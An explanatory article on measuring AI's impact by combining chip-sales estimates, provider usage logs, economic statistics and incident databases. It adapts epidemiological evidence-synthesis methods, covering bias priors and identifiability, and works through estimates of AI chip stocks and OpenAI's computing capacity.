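# Combining compute, usage, economic and incident data into estimates of AI's impact

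## The four kinds of data and what it means to combine them

Measuring the impact of artificial intelligence means estimating how much people use AI, what work it does for them, and how it affects output, jobs and safety. No single source covers all of this. Chip makers publish their revenue, AI companies keep records of what their customers type, statistical offices survey firms and households, and small groups of editors collect reports of AI systems causing harm. Each of these is a data stream, meaning a source that somebody updates regularly. The streams use different units, cover different populations and arrive at different speeds, so anyone who wants a single estimate needs a method for combining them. Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with infections that no register counts in full. Their solution, called evidence synthesis, is to use several partial sources in one statistical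 model to estimate the same unknown numbers.

### The four data streams

| Data stream | Who produces it | Unit | Delay | Population | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Research institutes, working from company accounts | Chips, computing capacity, megawatts | About a quarter | Chips from the largest designers, worldwide | Who runs the chips, where, and for what |
| Usage logs | AI providers | Conversations, messages, tokens | Whenever the provider publishes | One provider's users | Rival products, non-users, what became of the answer |
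| Economic statistics: surveys | Statistical offices | Share of firms, number of workers | A month to two years | Firms or households in one country | Often AI itself |
| Economic statistics: payrolls | Payroll companies | Jobs | A month or two | The company's clients | Other firms, and whether the worker uses AI |
| Economic statistics: productivity | Statistical offices | Output per hour or per unit of input | Months, then years of revision | A whole economy | Free services, and the cause of any change |
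| Incident databases | Non-profits, volunteers, international bodies | Incidents or news reports | Days to years | Events that somebody reported | Everything else, and how much use there was |

"Compute" means computing capacity. The main source for it here is *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from the research institute Epoch AI. Chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell, so Epoch's researchers estimate sales from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. They convert different chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated speed, so that they can add them together. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

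H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the world total had passed 15 million H100e. Most of the underlying estimates have a 90 percent interval that spans about a factor of two, and that interval covers only uncertainty in the count. Rated speed is theoretical, and Epoch counts a chip on delivery, which can be some time before anyone switches it on. Chip locations are even less certain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each were worth one H100, about 3 percent of Epoch's world total would be in China without appearing there in the sales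 records.

Governments have barely begun to collect their own data on compute. On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centres of one megawatt or more, with about 1,400 filers, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The proposal is open for comment until 26 January 2027. US regulators have also approved a register of electricity customers of 50 megawatts or more on the PJM grid in the eastern states, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Neither the survey nor the register tracks chips. The Chip Security Act would, but in mid-November it was still one of three candidates for inclusion in the Senate's defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's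 Doubts* (2026).

Usage logs are the records of conversations, requests or tokens that AI providers keep. A token is the small piece of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads or writes, and providers measure use in tokens. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published analyses of their own logs. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, reports that in Anthropic's first release, software development and writing made up about half of all usage, and that in 36 percent of occupations AI was used for at least a quarter of the tasks. Those shares describe only people who use Anthropic's Claude, and leave out those who use other AI products or none. Few outsiders can work with the raw records. Lee (2026), in *Position*, a paper urging machine-learning researchers to work on predicting labour effects,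 complains that much of the data is proprietary and inconsistent, which leads researchers to rely on noisy substitutes such as job advertisements.

Statistical offices produce the most careful of these data, but also the slowest or least direct. The US Annual Business Survey reaches 300,000 to 850,000 firms, depending on the year. Its 2023 round, published in autumn 2024, covered AI use from 2020 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey runs every two weeks and publishes results within a month, but only 10 to 15 percent of surveyed firms respond. The Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of more than 65,000 households, has no questions about AI.

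*Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American Economic Association's Committee on Economic Statistics, notes that household surveys record occupations but little about the employer, while business surveys generally do not record occupations. The US therefore has data on which firms use AI and on who does which job, but no ready way to link the two. National accounts also leave out free use of AI, which does not show up as household consumption in GDP. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) compares the 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service in May 2025 with an estimated 400 million weekly users, more than nine in ten of whom were using it free.

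Incident databases are the least systematic of the four. Volunteers and editors at the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, index cases that mostly come from the press, and the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles automatically. An event enters because somebody noticed it, blamed AI and wrote about it. Polls ask people directly, so they can reach victims whom no journalist writes about. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Epoch and the pollster Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model. But victims seldom know whether the attacker used AI.

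### What one wants to know, and how a number misses it

A target quantity is the thing one wants to know about the world, stated with its population, unit and date, such as the share of US businesses with employees that used AI in 2021. "AI use by American business" is too vague to estimate. In the Annual Business Survey, the 2021 share was 4.8 percent overall and 44.2 percent among businesses with at least 25,000 employees. Large firms employ many people, so the share of businesses that use AI substantially understates the share of people who work in such businesses, as the AEA committee points out. Differences in target also partly explain why estimates of business AI use in 2025 range from 9 to 78 percent, by Goldschlag's count.

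Often nobody can observe the target, so researchers measure a proxy, something that moves with it. Coyle and Poquiz suggest national electricity output as a useful indicator of AI use. Labour economists rely on occupational exposure scores, which measure how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or already does according to usage logs. A proxy becomes less reliable when its relationship to the target weakens. Electricity output, for example, is a poor guide to AI use in a year when chips become much more efficient.

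An estimate can miss its target in two ways, and they call for opposite remedies. Write the estimate as

y = θ + b + e

where θ is the target quantity, e is random error and b is bias. Random error is the part of the miss that would come out differently if one drew the sample again, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is the part that stays. The average squared miss is b² + σ²/n, where n is the sample size and σ² is the variance of a single observation, and only the second term contains n.

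Suppose that 20 percent of a country's workers use AI every day. A random survey of 2,500 workers will typically miss that figure by 0.8 percentage points. Now suppose an AI company finds that 30 percent of a million of its employed customers use AI daily. The random error is about 0.05 points, but the estimate is ten points too high, and sampling ten million customers would not fix that. This error is called selection bias, and it arises because the people observed differ from the people one wants to describe. It is a constant risk with usage logs.

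Two American sources on young workers show the same trade-off. The Current Population Survey takes a proper sample of the country, but according to Goldschlag it is too small to be useful for studying programmers aged 22 to 25. Payroll records from ADP, which pays one in six US workers, are plentiful enough. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses them to follow 4.6 million workers, but only at 25,000 firms that stayed in the sample for five years, and the lab says they do not represent the whole labour market. A larger payroll sample of the same kind would have the same bias. The reason to combine sources is that a second one with a different flaw can help.

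### From chips to jobs

The streams belong together because the things they measure feed one another. Chips produce tokens, tokens go into tasks, and tasks done with AI change what firms produce and whom they employ. Incidents branch off at the point of use. Each link needs a conversion, and written out as arithmetic the early ones look simple:

tokens = chips × share of them serving users × tokens per chip

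tasks = tokens ÷ tokens per task

Hardly any of these factors holds still. Take tokens per chip. Epoch's *Data Insights* put the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity. An analyst who had assumed a fixed output per H100e would have come out more than 40 percent low on agent capacity after twelve months. (Both figures are capacity. How much of it anyone used is another matter.)

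The share serving users is even less certain. Many chips do other work, such as training new models, and many belong to companies other than the famous laboratories, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports. The same analysis puts the growth of OpenAI's computing power at around fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025, so the total is a poor guide to any one company's share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives wide ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta because outsiders do not know how the two parent companies divide their chips between their AI laboratories, cloud customers and other uses.

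Arithmetic is not enough for the later steps. Lee distinguishes what AI systems can do from what people actually have them do, with the cost of adoption, managers' beliefs and workers' willingness in between. Firms also reorganize, and this shows up late in statistics. Coyle and Poquiz compare this to the arrival of steam. Tables of industrial inputs and outputs, had they existed then, would have recorded more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system that connected them. Measuring that would have required counts of factories and of textile workers in towns. Causation can also run the other way. A firm that cannot find staff may buy AI because of the shortage, and a naive analysis would then attribute the missing workers to AI.

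The incident branch has its own arithmetic:

database entries = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × reporting rate

The amount of use might be measured in conversations, hours or miles driven. The reporting rate is the share of real events that reach the database, which epidemiologists call ascertainment. If entries double in a year, people may have used AI twice as much, the systems may have become more dangerous, or journalists may have become more interested. It is impossible to tell which from the database alone. Usage logs could in principle supply the amount of use, which is the clearest example of why one kind of data has to be combined with another.

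### Three degrees of combination

A good test of combining sources is whether the combination supports a claim that someone could check and that no single source supports. A page of charts from different sources can look informative without passing this test.

The loosest way to combine data is to show indicators side by side. Stanford's AI Economic Indicators, which launched in June 2026, has three dashboards. One covers payrolls, another collects surveys of AI adoption, and the third tracks 12 national series for signs of AI-driven explosive growth. As of May 2026, seven of the 12 gave no evidence of it, three gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. This tally only sorts the series into categories. One of the two "strong" series is the share of income that goes to capital, and the lab's own caption describes its rise as a long-running trend. Because the rise began well before chatbots,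 it is weak evidence about their effects. Showing indicators side by side lets readers see each source unaltered, but they have to combine the evidence themselves.

Part of the payroll dashboard does go further. The Stanford team uses Anthropic's logs to rank occupations by how people work with Claude, then tracks the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP data. Their employment fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks. The team found no clear pattern where users mostly work alongside the model. Neither the logs nor the payrolls could have shown this alone, and other payroll data could contradict it. The finding therefore passes the test, but it is a correlation and reflects any peculiarities of Claude's users.

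The next degree is an arithmetic cross-check, in which someone derives the same quantity by two routes and compares the results. Epoch AI divided Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices and calculated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the figure at 3 million, outside China. Neither revenue nor a chip count is enough to calculate the average price, but together they imply that it was about 15 percent lower than Epoch had assumed, if Huang's count and Epoch's split of revenue between chip types are both right.

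Cross-checking estimates is useful only to the extent that they are independent. For the older H100 generation, Epoch's estimate of 4.3 million is close to Huang's figure of 4 million, but Epoch had already adjusted its price range partly in response to Huang's statement, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Epoch chose to leave the Blackwell gap open after listing possible causes, among them cheaper variants in the mix and prices set slightly too high. A joint statistical model, the third degree, would have to put the gap somewhere. In such a model each source i gets its own equation,

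yᵢ = gᵢ(θ) + bᵢ + eᵢ

where θ now stands for all the unknowns together (chips, prices, shares in use), gᵢ is the conversion that turns them into what source i records, and bᵢ is a bias parameter, an explicit unknown for how far that source is systematically off. Fitting every equation at once moves all the unknowns together. A higher chip count pulls the price down, and the lower price then alters every other estimate that depends on it. The result is a range for each quantity, including quantities that nobody measured. It also exposes conflict, meaning sources that disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow.

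Combining sources also requires more assumptions. With two sources for one quantity, the data determine the difference between their biases but not the size of either bias. If Epoch's figure is 460,000 chips below Huang's, no amount of fitting will show which one is wrong. That takes outside knowledge, such as a representative survey or a firm reason to trust one of the two.

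## How epidemiologists estimate what no single source measures

Epidemiologists often have to estimate quantities that nobody records, such as the number of people who have HIV and do not know it. The UK Health Security Agency's *HIV Action Plan monitoring and evaluation framework* (2026) estimates that there were 6,000 such people in England in 2024, with a 95 percent interval from 4,600 to 8,900. The agency's statisticians got this figure by fitting one model to the census, the registers of diagnosed patients and surveys of how common the infection is. The method is called multi-parameter evidence synthesis, and UK officials have used it for HIV since 2005, according to *Estimation of HIV Burden through Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (De Angelis, Presanis and colleagues, 2014).

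The older method was to split the population into risk groups, multiply each group's size by the share infected, and add the results. This works only if someone has measured both numbers for every group. It also can't use evidence about a combination of the two, such as the total number of diagnosed patients, and much of the available evidence is of this kind.

### From unknowns to a posterior

The analyst starts by listing the unknowns, called basic parameters. For HIV, each risk group has three: the group's share of the population (ρ), the share of the group that is infected (π), and the share of those infections that have been diagnosed (δ). Each parameter gets a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst knows about it before looking at the data. If the analyst knows nothing, the prior is flat.

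Next come the functional parameters, which are quantities one can compute from the basic ones. With N for the whole population,

diagnosed infections in a group = N × ρ × π × δ

undiagnosed infections in a group = N × ρ × π × (1 − δ)

Most sources measure functional parameters. For example, the national register gives the total number of diagnosed infections across all groups, which constrains ρ, π and δ together but doesn't measure any of them separately. With 13 risk groups and three regions, De Angelis and colleagues had to estimate 111 unknowns, so they needed every constraint they could find.

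Each source then gets a likelihood, a formula for how probable its data would be under any given values of the unknowns. If a laboratory finds flu virus in 30 of 100 swabs, a true rate of 30 percent makes that result unremarkable and a true rate of 10 percent makes it all but impossible. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by all the likelihoods. De Angelis and Presanis (2018), in *Analysing Multiple Epidemic Data Sources*, write the general form as

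p(θ | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ p(θ) × p(y₁ | ψ₁(θ)) × … × p(yₙ | ψₙ(θ))

where θ is the set of basic parameters, yᵢ is the data from source i, and ψᵢ(θ) is the functional parameter that source i measures (the conversion gᵢ of the previous section). The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution of the unknowns after the data have come in.

Epidemiologists can rarely work out that product on paper, so they use a computer to draw many thousands of complete sets of values for θ, each with a frequency proportional to its posterior probability. This technique is called Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each set gives a value for every functional parameter, including those that no source measures directly, and the middle 95 percent of a parameter's values is its 95 percent credible interval. Uncertainty in one source therefore carries through to every quantity that depends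 on it, without a separate error formula.

### A worked case: influenza in the Netherlands

In *An evidence synthesis approach to estimating the incidence of seasonal influenza*, McDonald, Presanis and colleagues (2013) estimated how many people in the Netherlands fall ill with flu in an ordinary year. This is hard to measure because most people with a fever and a cough stay at home, and most of those who see a doctor have some other infection. The team used data from around 2005 to 2007, before the 2009 pandemic changed the pattern.

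Apart from population figures, the researchers had three kinds of evidence. A network of 45 general practices, covering about 0.8 percent of the population, recorded every consultation for flu-like illness. The same practices sent nose and throat swabs to a laboratory, which tested them for the virus. Members of an internet panel, the Great Influenza Survey, reported their symptoms and whether they had gone to a general practitioner (GP).

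For each of five age groups the model has three basic parameters, all with flat priors between 0 and 1: the chance of a flu-like illness in a year (c₁), the chance that such an illness really is flu (c₂), and the reporting rate (d), here the chance that somebody with a flu-like illness sees a GP. One more unknown, the test's sensitivity s, lies between 95 and 100 percent. The likelihoods are

panel members who saw a GP ~ Binomial(panel members with flu-like illness, d)

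GP consultations ~ Binomial(patients of the 45 practices, d × c₁)

positive swabs ~ Binomial(swabs tested, s × c₂)

Binomial(n, p) is the distribution of the number of successes in n tries that each succeed with probability p. The goal is to estimate the share of people who fall ill with flu in a year, which is a functional parameter equal to c₁ × c₂.

The calculation for people aged 15 to 44 starts with the published estimates, which imply that about 1.6 percent of them saw a GP with flu-like illness in a year. Only 19.6 percent of panel members of that age with such an illness had gone to a GP, so the share of the age group who were ill must be about five times as large, or 8.1 percent. The laboratory found the virus in 30.7 percent of swabs, which becomes 31.6 percent after allowing for infections that the test misses. Multiplying 8.1 percent by 31.6 percent gives an estimate that 2.6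 percent of the age group were ill with the virus.

| Age | Share with flu-like illness who saw a GP | Swabs positive | Estimated flu-like illness per year | Estimated flu with symptoms per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 24.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | 4.9% (2.1–13.7) |
| 5–14 | 24.3% | 41.5% | 7.0% | 3.0% (2.0–4.7) |
| 15–44 | 19.6% | 30.7% | 8.1% | 2.6% (2.1–3.2) |
| 45–64 | 22.0% | 26.3% | 7.0% | 1.9% (1.4–2.5) |
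| 65 and over | 30.9% | 25.0% | 6.5% | 1.7% (1.0–3.0) |

The estimate for the whole country is 2.5 percent (2.1 to 3.2), or 410,200 people a year (338,500 to 518,600). Earlier Dutch estimates used less of the evidence. One was 4.8 percent because it corrected for people who don't see a doctor but not for other viruses. Another, based only on GP consultations, was between 1 and 2 percent.

The interval for small children is very wide, mostly because c₁ could be anything from 9 to 48 percent. The most likely reason for that range is that the internet panel included few children, so there is little evidence on how often parents take them to a doctor.

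More worryingly, the intervals leave out possible bias in the reporting rate, which comes from a panel of volunteers and has no bias parameter in the model. McDonald and colleagues note that children and old people probably see a GP more often than the panel suggests, which would make the flu estimate too high, while people with mild symptoms see one less often, which would make it too low. They also tried adding hospital patients to the model. Because they lacked data by age, they had to assume that flu put the same share of patients in hospital at every age. This assumption conflicted with the other evidence, so they dropped that version.

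A second Dutch study, *An evidence synthesis approach to estimating the incidence of symptomatic pertussis infection* (McDonald, Teunis and colleagues, 2015), relies more on indirect evidence to estimate cases of whooping cough from 2005 to 2011. Dutch doctors must by law report the disease, but they see and recognise only a fraction of cases. A blood survey in 2006 and 2007 showed how many people had recently been infected, and studies of infected people showed how many of them had coughed. From these, the study estimated that the true number of symptomatic cases was 10 times the number reported among 10- to 19-year-olds, and 69 times among people aged 60 and over.

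The blood survey provided data for only one of the seven years. To cover the others, the team assumed that the reporting rate in each age group never changed, so they treated every rise or fall in notifications as a rise or fall in disease. They estimated 283,300 symptomatic cases in 2008 and 125,600 in 2010. They say they fixed the rate to help make the model estimable. If doctors were more alert to whooping cough in 2008, part of that peak came from better reporting. Anyone who calibrates a fast source of AI data against a single survey also has to assume a constant reporting rate.

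### Why the most precise source should not always win

There is a much simpler way to combine two estimates of one quantity, which is to average them with weights that reflect their precision. The usual weight is one over the squared standard error:

combined estimate = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂) ÷ (w₁ + w₂), with wᵢ = 1 ÷ seᵢ²

If random error is the only problem, no other weighted average of independent sources is more precise. Here is what happens when it is not the only problem, with invented numbers. A random survey of 600 workers finds that 40 percent used AI at work last week, with a standard error of 2 points. A software company checks its logs for 210,000 employees of its business customers and finds 30 percent, with a standard error of 0.1 points. The weights are 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 for the survey and 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 for the logs, so

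(0.25 × 40 + 100 × 30) ÷ 100.25 = 30.0 percent

with a standard error of 0.1. The survey might as well not exist. Yet the logs suffer from selection bias, since they miss everybody who used a rival's product. The formula has confused a large source with an accurate one.

The analyst can correct this by giving the logs a bias parameter, b, as in the equation y = θ + b + e. Suppose the analyst thinks the logs could easily be 10 points too high or too low, and so gives b a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The variance of the logs as a measure of the target becomes 0.1² + 10² = 100.01, their weight drops from 100 to 0.01, and the combined estimate becomes 39.6 percent with a standard error of 2.0.

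| Standard deviation allowed for the logs' bias | Combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (logs taken at face value) | 30.0% | 0.1 |
| 2 points | 35.0% | 1.4 |
| 5 points | 38.6% | 1.9 |
| 10 points | 39.6% | 2.0 |

The logs are still useful because the model also estimates how far off their figure is, about 9.6 points too low. If the company publishes its figure every week and the survey comes once a year, adding that amount to the weekly figure can give a decent estimate between surveys, as long as the bias stays the same.

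The answer changes by almost ten points depending on the number in the table's left-hand column, which is awkward because the analyst chose that number.

### Where bias priors come from

*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) is one attempt to find such numbers. It considers whether to give all pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood a routine injection that prevents them from forming antibodies against a baby's blood. Most of the studies were poor. Many compared treated women with women from earlier years, and doses and populations differed from those in Britain. The official UK appraisal had therefore relied mainly on the two most relevant of the 11 studies. Turner and colleagues wanted to use eight and discount each according to its faults.

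They wrote down the exact target question, and for each study an ideal version of it without any flaws of execution. The gap between the real study and the ideal one is a matter of rigour, and the gap between the ideal one and the target question is a matter of relevance. Four assessors then went through a checklist of possible biases and gave each bias a range. They chose ranges so that the truth was twice as likely to lie inside as outside, since people judge moderate certainty better than near-certainty. The middle of a range says how far to shift a study's result, and its width says how much variance to add:

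weight of a study = 1 ÷ (its sampling variance + variance of its biases + leftover variation between studies)

Without adjustment, the eight studies gave an odds ratio of 0.28 (0.17 to 0.46), where 1 would mean that the injection had no effect. With adjustment, it was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The estimate changed by only about 10 percent, but its variance almost tripled, which is equivalent to discarding about 60 percent of the recorded cases. The largest and most precise study lost the most precision. The treatment still worked, but the evidence for it was much weaker than the standard calculation suggested.

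The priors were the opinions of four assessors, who were the paper's own authors and could see the results of the studies they were marking down. Their separate opinions led to similar odds ratios (0.26, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.31), which is somewhat reassuring. But the assessors treated the biases of different studies as independent. Turner and colleagues concede that studies of the same kind probably err in the same direction, in which case the true uncertainty is larger still. Each assessor spent at least two hours per study, and whoever filled in the checklist spent three more.

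More recent work still depends on judgement. *A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* (2025) states that the values or distributions of bias parameters must come from external information. In *Estimating the Number of Opioid Overdoses in British Columbia Using Relational Evidence* (2025), that information consisted of bounds that experts set after consulting several other datasets.

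### When the data cannot separate bias from truth

A parameter is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. In the Dutch flu model, the GP records alone inform only the product d × c₁. For people aged 15 to 44, that product is about 1.6 percent, which could mean that 8 percent fell ill and a fifth of them saw a doctor, or that 4 percent fell ill and two-fifths of them did. Both fit the GP records equally well, and recruiting a thousand more practices would not change that. Only the internet panel can distinguish them, because it provides separate evidence on d.

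Bias parameters cause the same problem. In the invented example, the survey had no bias. If it has one too, again with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combined estimate becomes 34.9 percent with a standard error of 7.1. The standard error would still be 7.1 if both samples were infinitely large, because the data determine only the difference between the biases, as with the two counts of Blackwell chips. The rest depends on the priors.

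Rosinska, Gwiazda and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian evidence synthesis to estimate HIV prevalence*, estimated what share of men who have sex with men in Poland had HIV at the end of 2009. They combined results from voluntary testing centres, self-reported diagnoses from an internet survey, the national case register, and a household survey of sexual behaviour. A model that treated all four sources as unbiased fitted the data badly. Allowing for bias in the internet survey fixed this and gave an estimated prevalence of 9.9 percent, with 93 percent of infections undiagnosed. But testing centres attract people who have some reason to worry, so the team allowed for bias in the centres' results too. The interval for prevalence then ran from 1.6 to 11.0 percent, and there were signs that the distribution had two peaks.

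To get a usable estimate, the team assumed that the internet survey and the testing centres overstated infection by the same factor. This gave a prevalence of 2.3 percent, with 68 percent of infections undiagnosed. By the team's own measure, this model fit the data as well as the one that gave 9.9 percent, but they preferred 2.3 percent for reasons outside the model. The higher estimate implied that 93 percent of infections were undiagnosed, in which case many men should have reached a doctor late in the disease, yet only about a tenth of new diagnoses were late. A 2004 study in 12 cities had also found just 40 percent undiagnosed. These reasons are good but circumstantial, and the 2.3 percent estimate depends mostly on the equal-bias assumption. When the team let the two biases differ more, higher prevalence values reappeared.

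A Bayesian model returns an estimate even when the data do not identify the parameter, because the prior supplies the missing information. *A computationally efficient framework for realistic epidemic modelling* (2025) counts this as a strength of the approach, which it is when the prior reflects real knowledge. But the output looks the same when the prior does not. Plotting each prior against its posterior is a simple check. If the two curves coincide, the data have added nothing about that parameter.

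### Four problems that remain

*Four key challenges in infectious disease modelling using data from multiple sources* (De Angelis, Presanis and colleagues, 2015) describes what the method still does badly, starting with how to weight the sources. Leaving out the weaker ones loses information and can introduce bias, but keeping them means that somebody must decide how much each should count. The paper gives no general rule for this and warns that results are rarely robust to the choice. It does advise that a bias prior should specify at least the direction of the bias, because otherwise the bias parameter absorbs every discrepancy without explaining any. The prior in the invented example is centred on zero, so it does not follow this advice. For usage logs the direction can be hard to determine, since an AI company's customers probably use more AI than other people but also use rival products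 that its logs miss.

Dependence between sources is harder to detect. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the sources are independent given the unknowns. In the 2009 flu pandemic, people in Britain with symptoms could see a GP or contact a national telephone and internet service, and some may have done both. Nobody knew how many did, so the few studies that used both sources treated them as independent. When two sources share cases, a model that assumes independence counts the same evidence twice, and its uncertainty interval is too narrow.

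These models can also be slow to run. De Angelis and Presanis report that a single run of the sampler took more than four hours to reconstruct the 2009 epidemic in London. That is tolerable after the epidemic, but awkward when new data arrive every day and analysts want to compare several versions of the model. One solution is to fit parts of the model separately and join them afterwards.

The last challenge is to check which quantities the data can identify, whether the sources conflict, and which of them most affect the finished model's estimates. For the 2009 pandemic in the UK, modellers needed at least three of their four kinds of evidence to estimate both the timing and the size of the epidemic, but they discovered this only informally. De Angelis and colleagues would like to see more use of formal value-of-information methods, which estimate how much a further dataset would improve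 a decision before it is collected.

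## Counting AI chips from several directions

Nobody keeps an official count of the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate the number from records made for other purposes. Chipmakers and the manufacturers that supply them report revenue to shareholders. Some data centre operators announce how many megawatts they run, and the press sometimes reports AI companies' cloud bills. Researchers can convert each of these figures into a number of chips, and occasionally two figures cover the same chips.

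An estimate of "the stock of AI computing power" first needs to specify whether it counts chips sold, chips switched on or chips that a particular company uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to start running after delivery, about 16 million H100e were running on that date. If they take six months, about 12 million were.

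Evidence on the delay between a chip's sale and its use is thin. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, which first reported a delay of about three months and later one of weeks. Even a correct average can mislead. Suppose the total number of chips sold has tripled in a year to 20 million, a third of all chips go into use immediately, and the rest sit in storage for a year. 11.1 million chips are running, but an analyst who applied a one-year delay to every chip would report 6.7 million.

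A chip's owner and its user can also be different companies. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre near Memphis from SpaceX, so SpaceX owns the chips that supply Anthropic's computing power. Adding a count of chips by owner to a count by user will count those chips twice.

### What an H100e leaves out

One H100-equivalent (H100e) represents 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the H100's rated speed. Each Blackwell chip in a GB200 system counts as 2.53 H100e. The unit is most misleading for the H20, which counts as 0.15.

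After US export rules tightened their limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for China with slower arithmetic but fast memory. A chip answering users' questions spends much of its time fetching the model from memory, so the H20 does that job well. According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at serving models. Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100e. Counting each as a full H100, as one might for serving, would raise the total for all the foreign chips China has bought legally from about 460,000 to about 1.7 million. A total in H100e is therefore a better guide to training than to how many users a country could serve. Estimating the number of users requires converting chips into tokens.

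Huawei's chips come to about 700,000 H100e by their rated speed, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well they perform in practice.

### Revenue, prices and wafers

For Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, Epoch AI estimates the number of each type from

chips sold = computing revenue × share of revenue from that type ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its data center compute revenue every quarter, and the total from February to October 2025 was $111.0 billion. The split between chip types comes from the company's remarks to investors, for instance that Blackwell made up nearly 70 percent of this revenue in the quarter to April.

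Prices are the weak part of the estimate. Epoch's researchers could only place them between $22,000 and $30,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2025, and between $33,000 and $42,000 for each chip in a GB200 system. Part of the difficulty is that Nvidia sells some of its chips in complete servers, which cost more per chip. One estimate from 2023 put the eight chips in an H100 server at about $24,000 each, but the complete server at about $34,000 per chip.

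Besides the Blackwell gap, Jensen Huang's totals conflict with Epoch's revenue estimate for the H100 generation. Huang said that generation's 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Using Nvidia's own commentary, Epoch's researchers attribute about $126 billion to it. At $25,000 a chip, that would be about 5 million chips, and rounding can't explain the difference. Either the average price was closer to $30,000, or some of the $126 billion came from other products.

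Analysts can also start further up the supply chain, by counting wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the most advanced silicon wafers, earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025. Using a price of about $20,000 a wafer, Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped 400,000 wafers that quarter. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated 385,000.

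Counting TSMC's wafers doesn't give an independent count of AI chips, because the wafers also go into other products. Epoch's researchers estimate how many became AI chips by multiplying their own sales estimates by the wafers each chip needs, so overestimating sales by 10 percent would inflate the wafer estimate by about as much. Component supply can still set an upper limit on sales. Virtually every high-end AI chip goes through one kind of TSMC packaging line, and at the end of 2025 those lines could handle 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month. A sales estimate that required more than that would be too high.

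### Two routes to OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts of electricity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting gigawatts to H100e requires knowing which chips draw the power. An H100, with its share of the surrounding equipment, takes about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 H100e. A GB200 chip takes about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200 chips provides about 1,210.

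Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold a few months before. Dividing OpenAI's megawatts among chips in those proportions gives 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The estimate is uncertain partly because OpenAI's figure may include cooling and other overheads as well as computing equipment, which would leave power for fewer chips. Epoch's researchers put the chance of this at 10 percent.

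CoreWeave has disclosed both its chip count and its power, which allows a test of the estimated watts per chip. During 2024 it added 197,000 chips, almost all of the H100 generation, and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI had calculated 1,454 watts from server specifications. The test covers only one company and one chip generation, but it is a proper check because CoreWeave counted its own chips.

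The other route starts from money. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A year's bill is not a stock on a given day, so one first has to estimate how fast the company was spending on 31 December:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

No power figure exists for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so its chip count has to be calculated from spending. The estimate is $3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours), or 209,000 H100e. The $3.58 billion is inferred from a growth curve drawn through the yearly totals for 2024 and 2025, not reported, and other plausible curves give $2.5 billion to $5 billion.

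For OpenAI, the two routes give these results, with 90 percent intervals:

| | From power | From cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41) |
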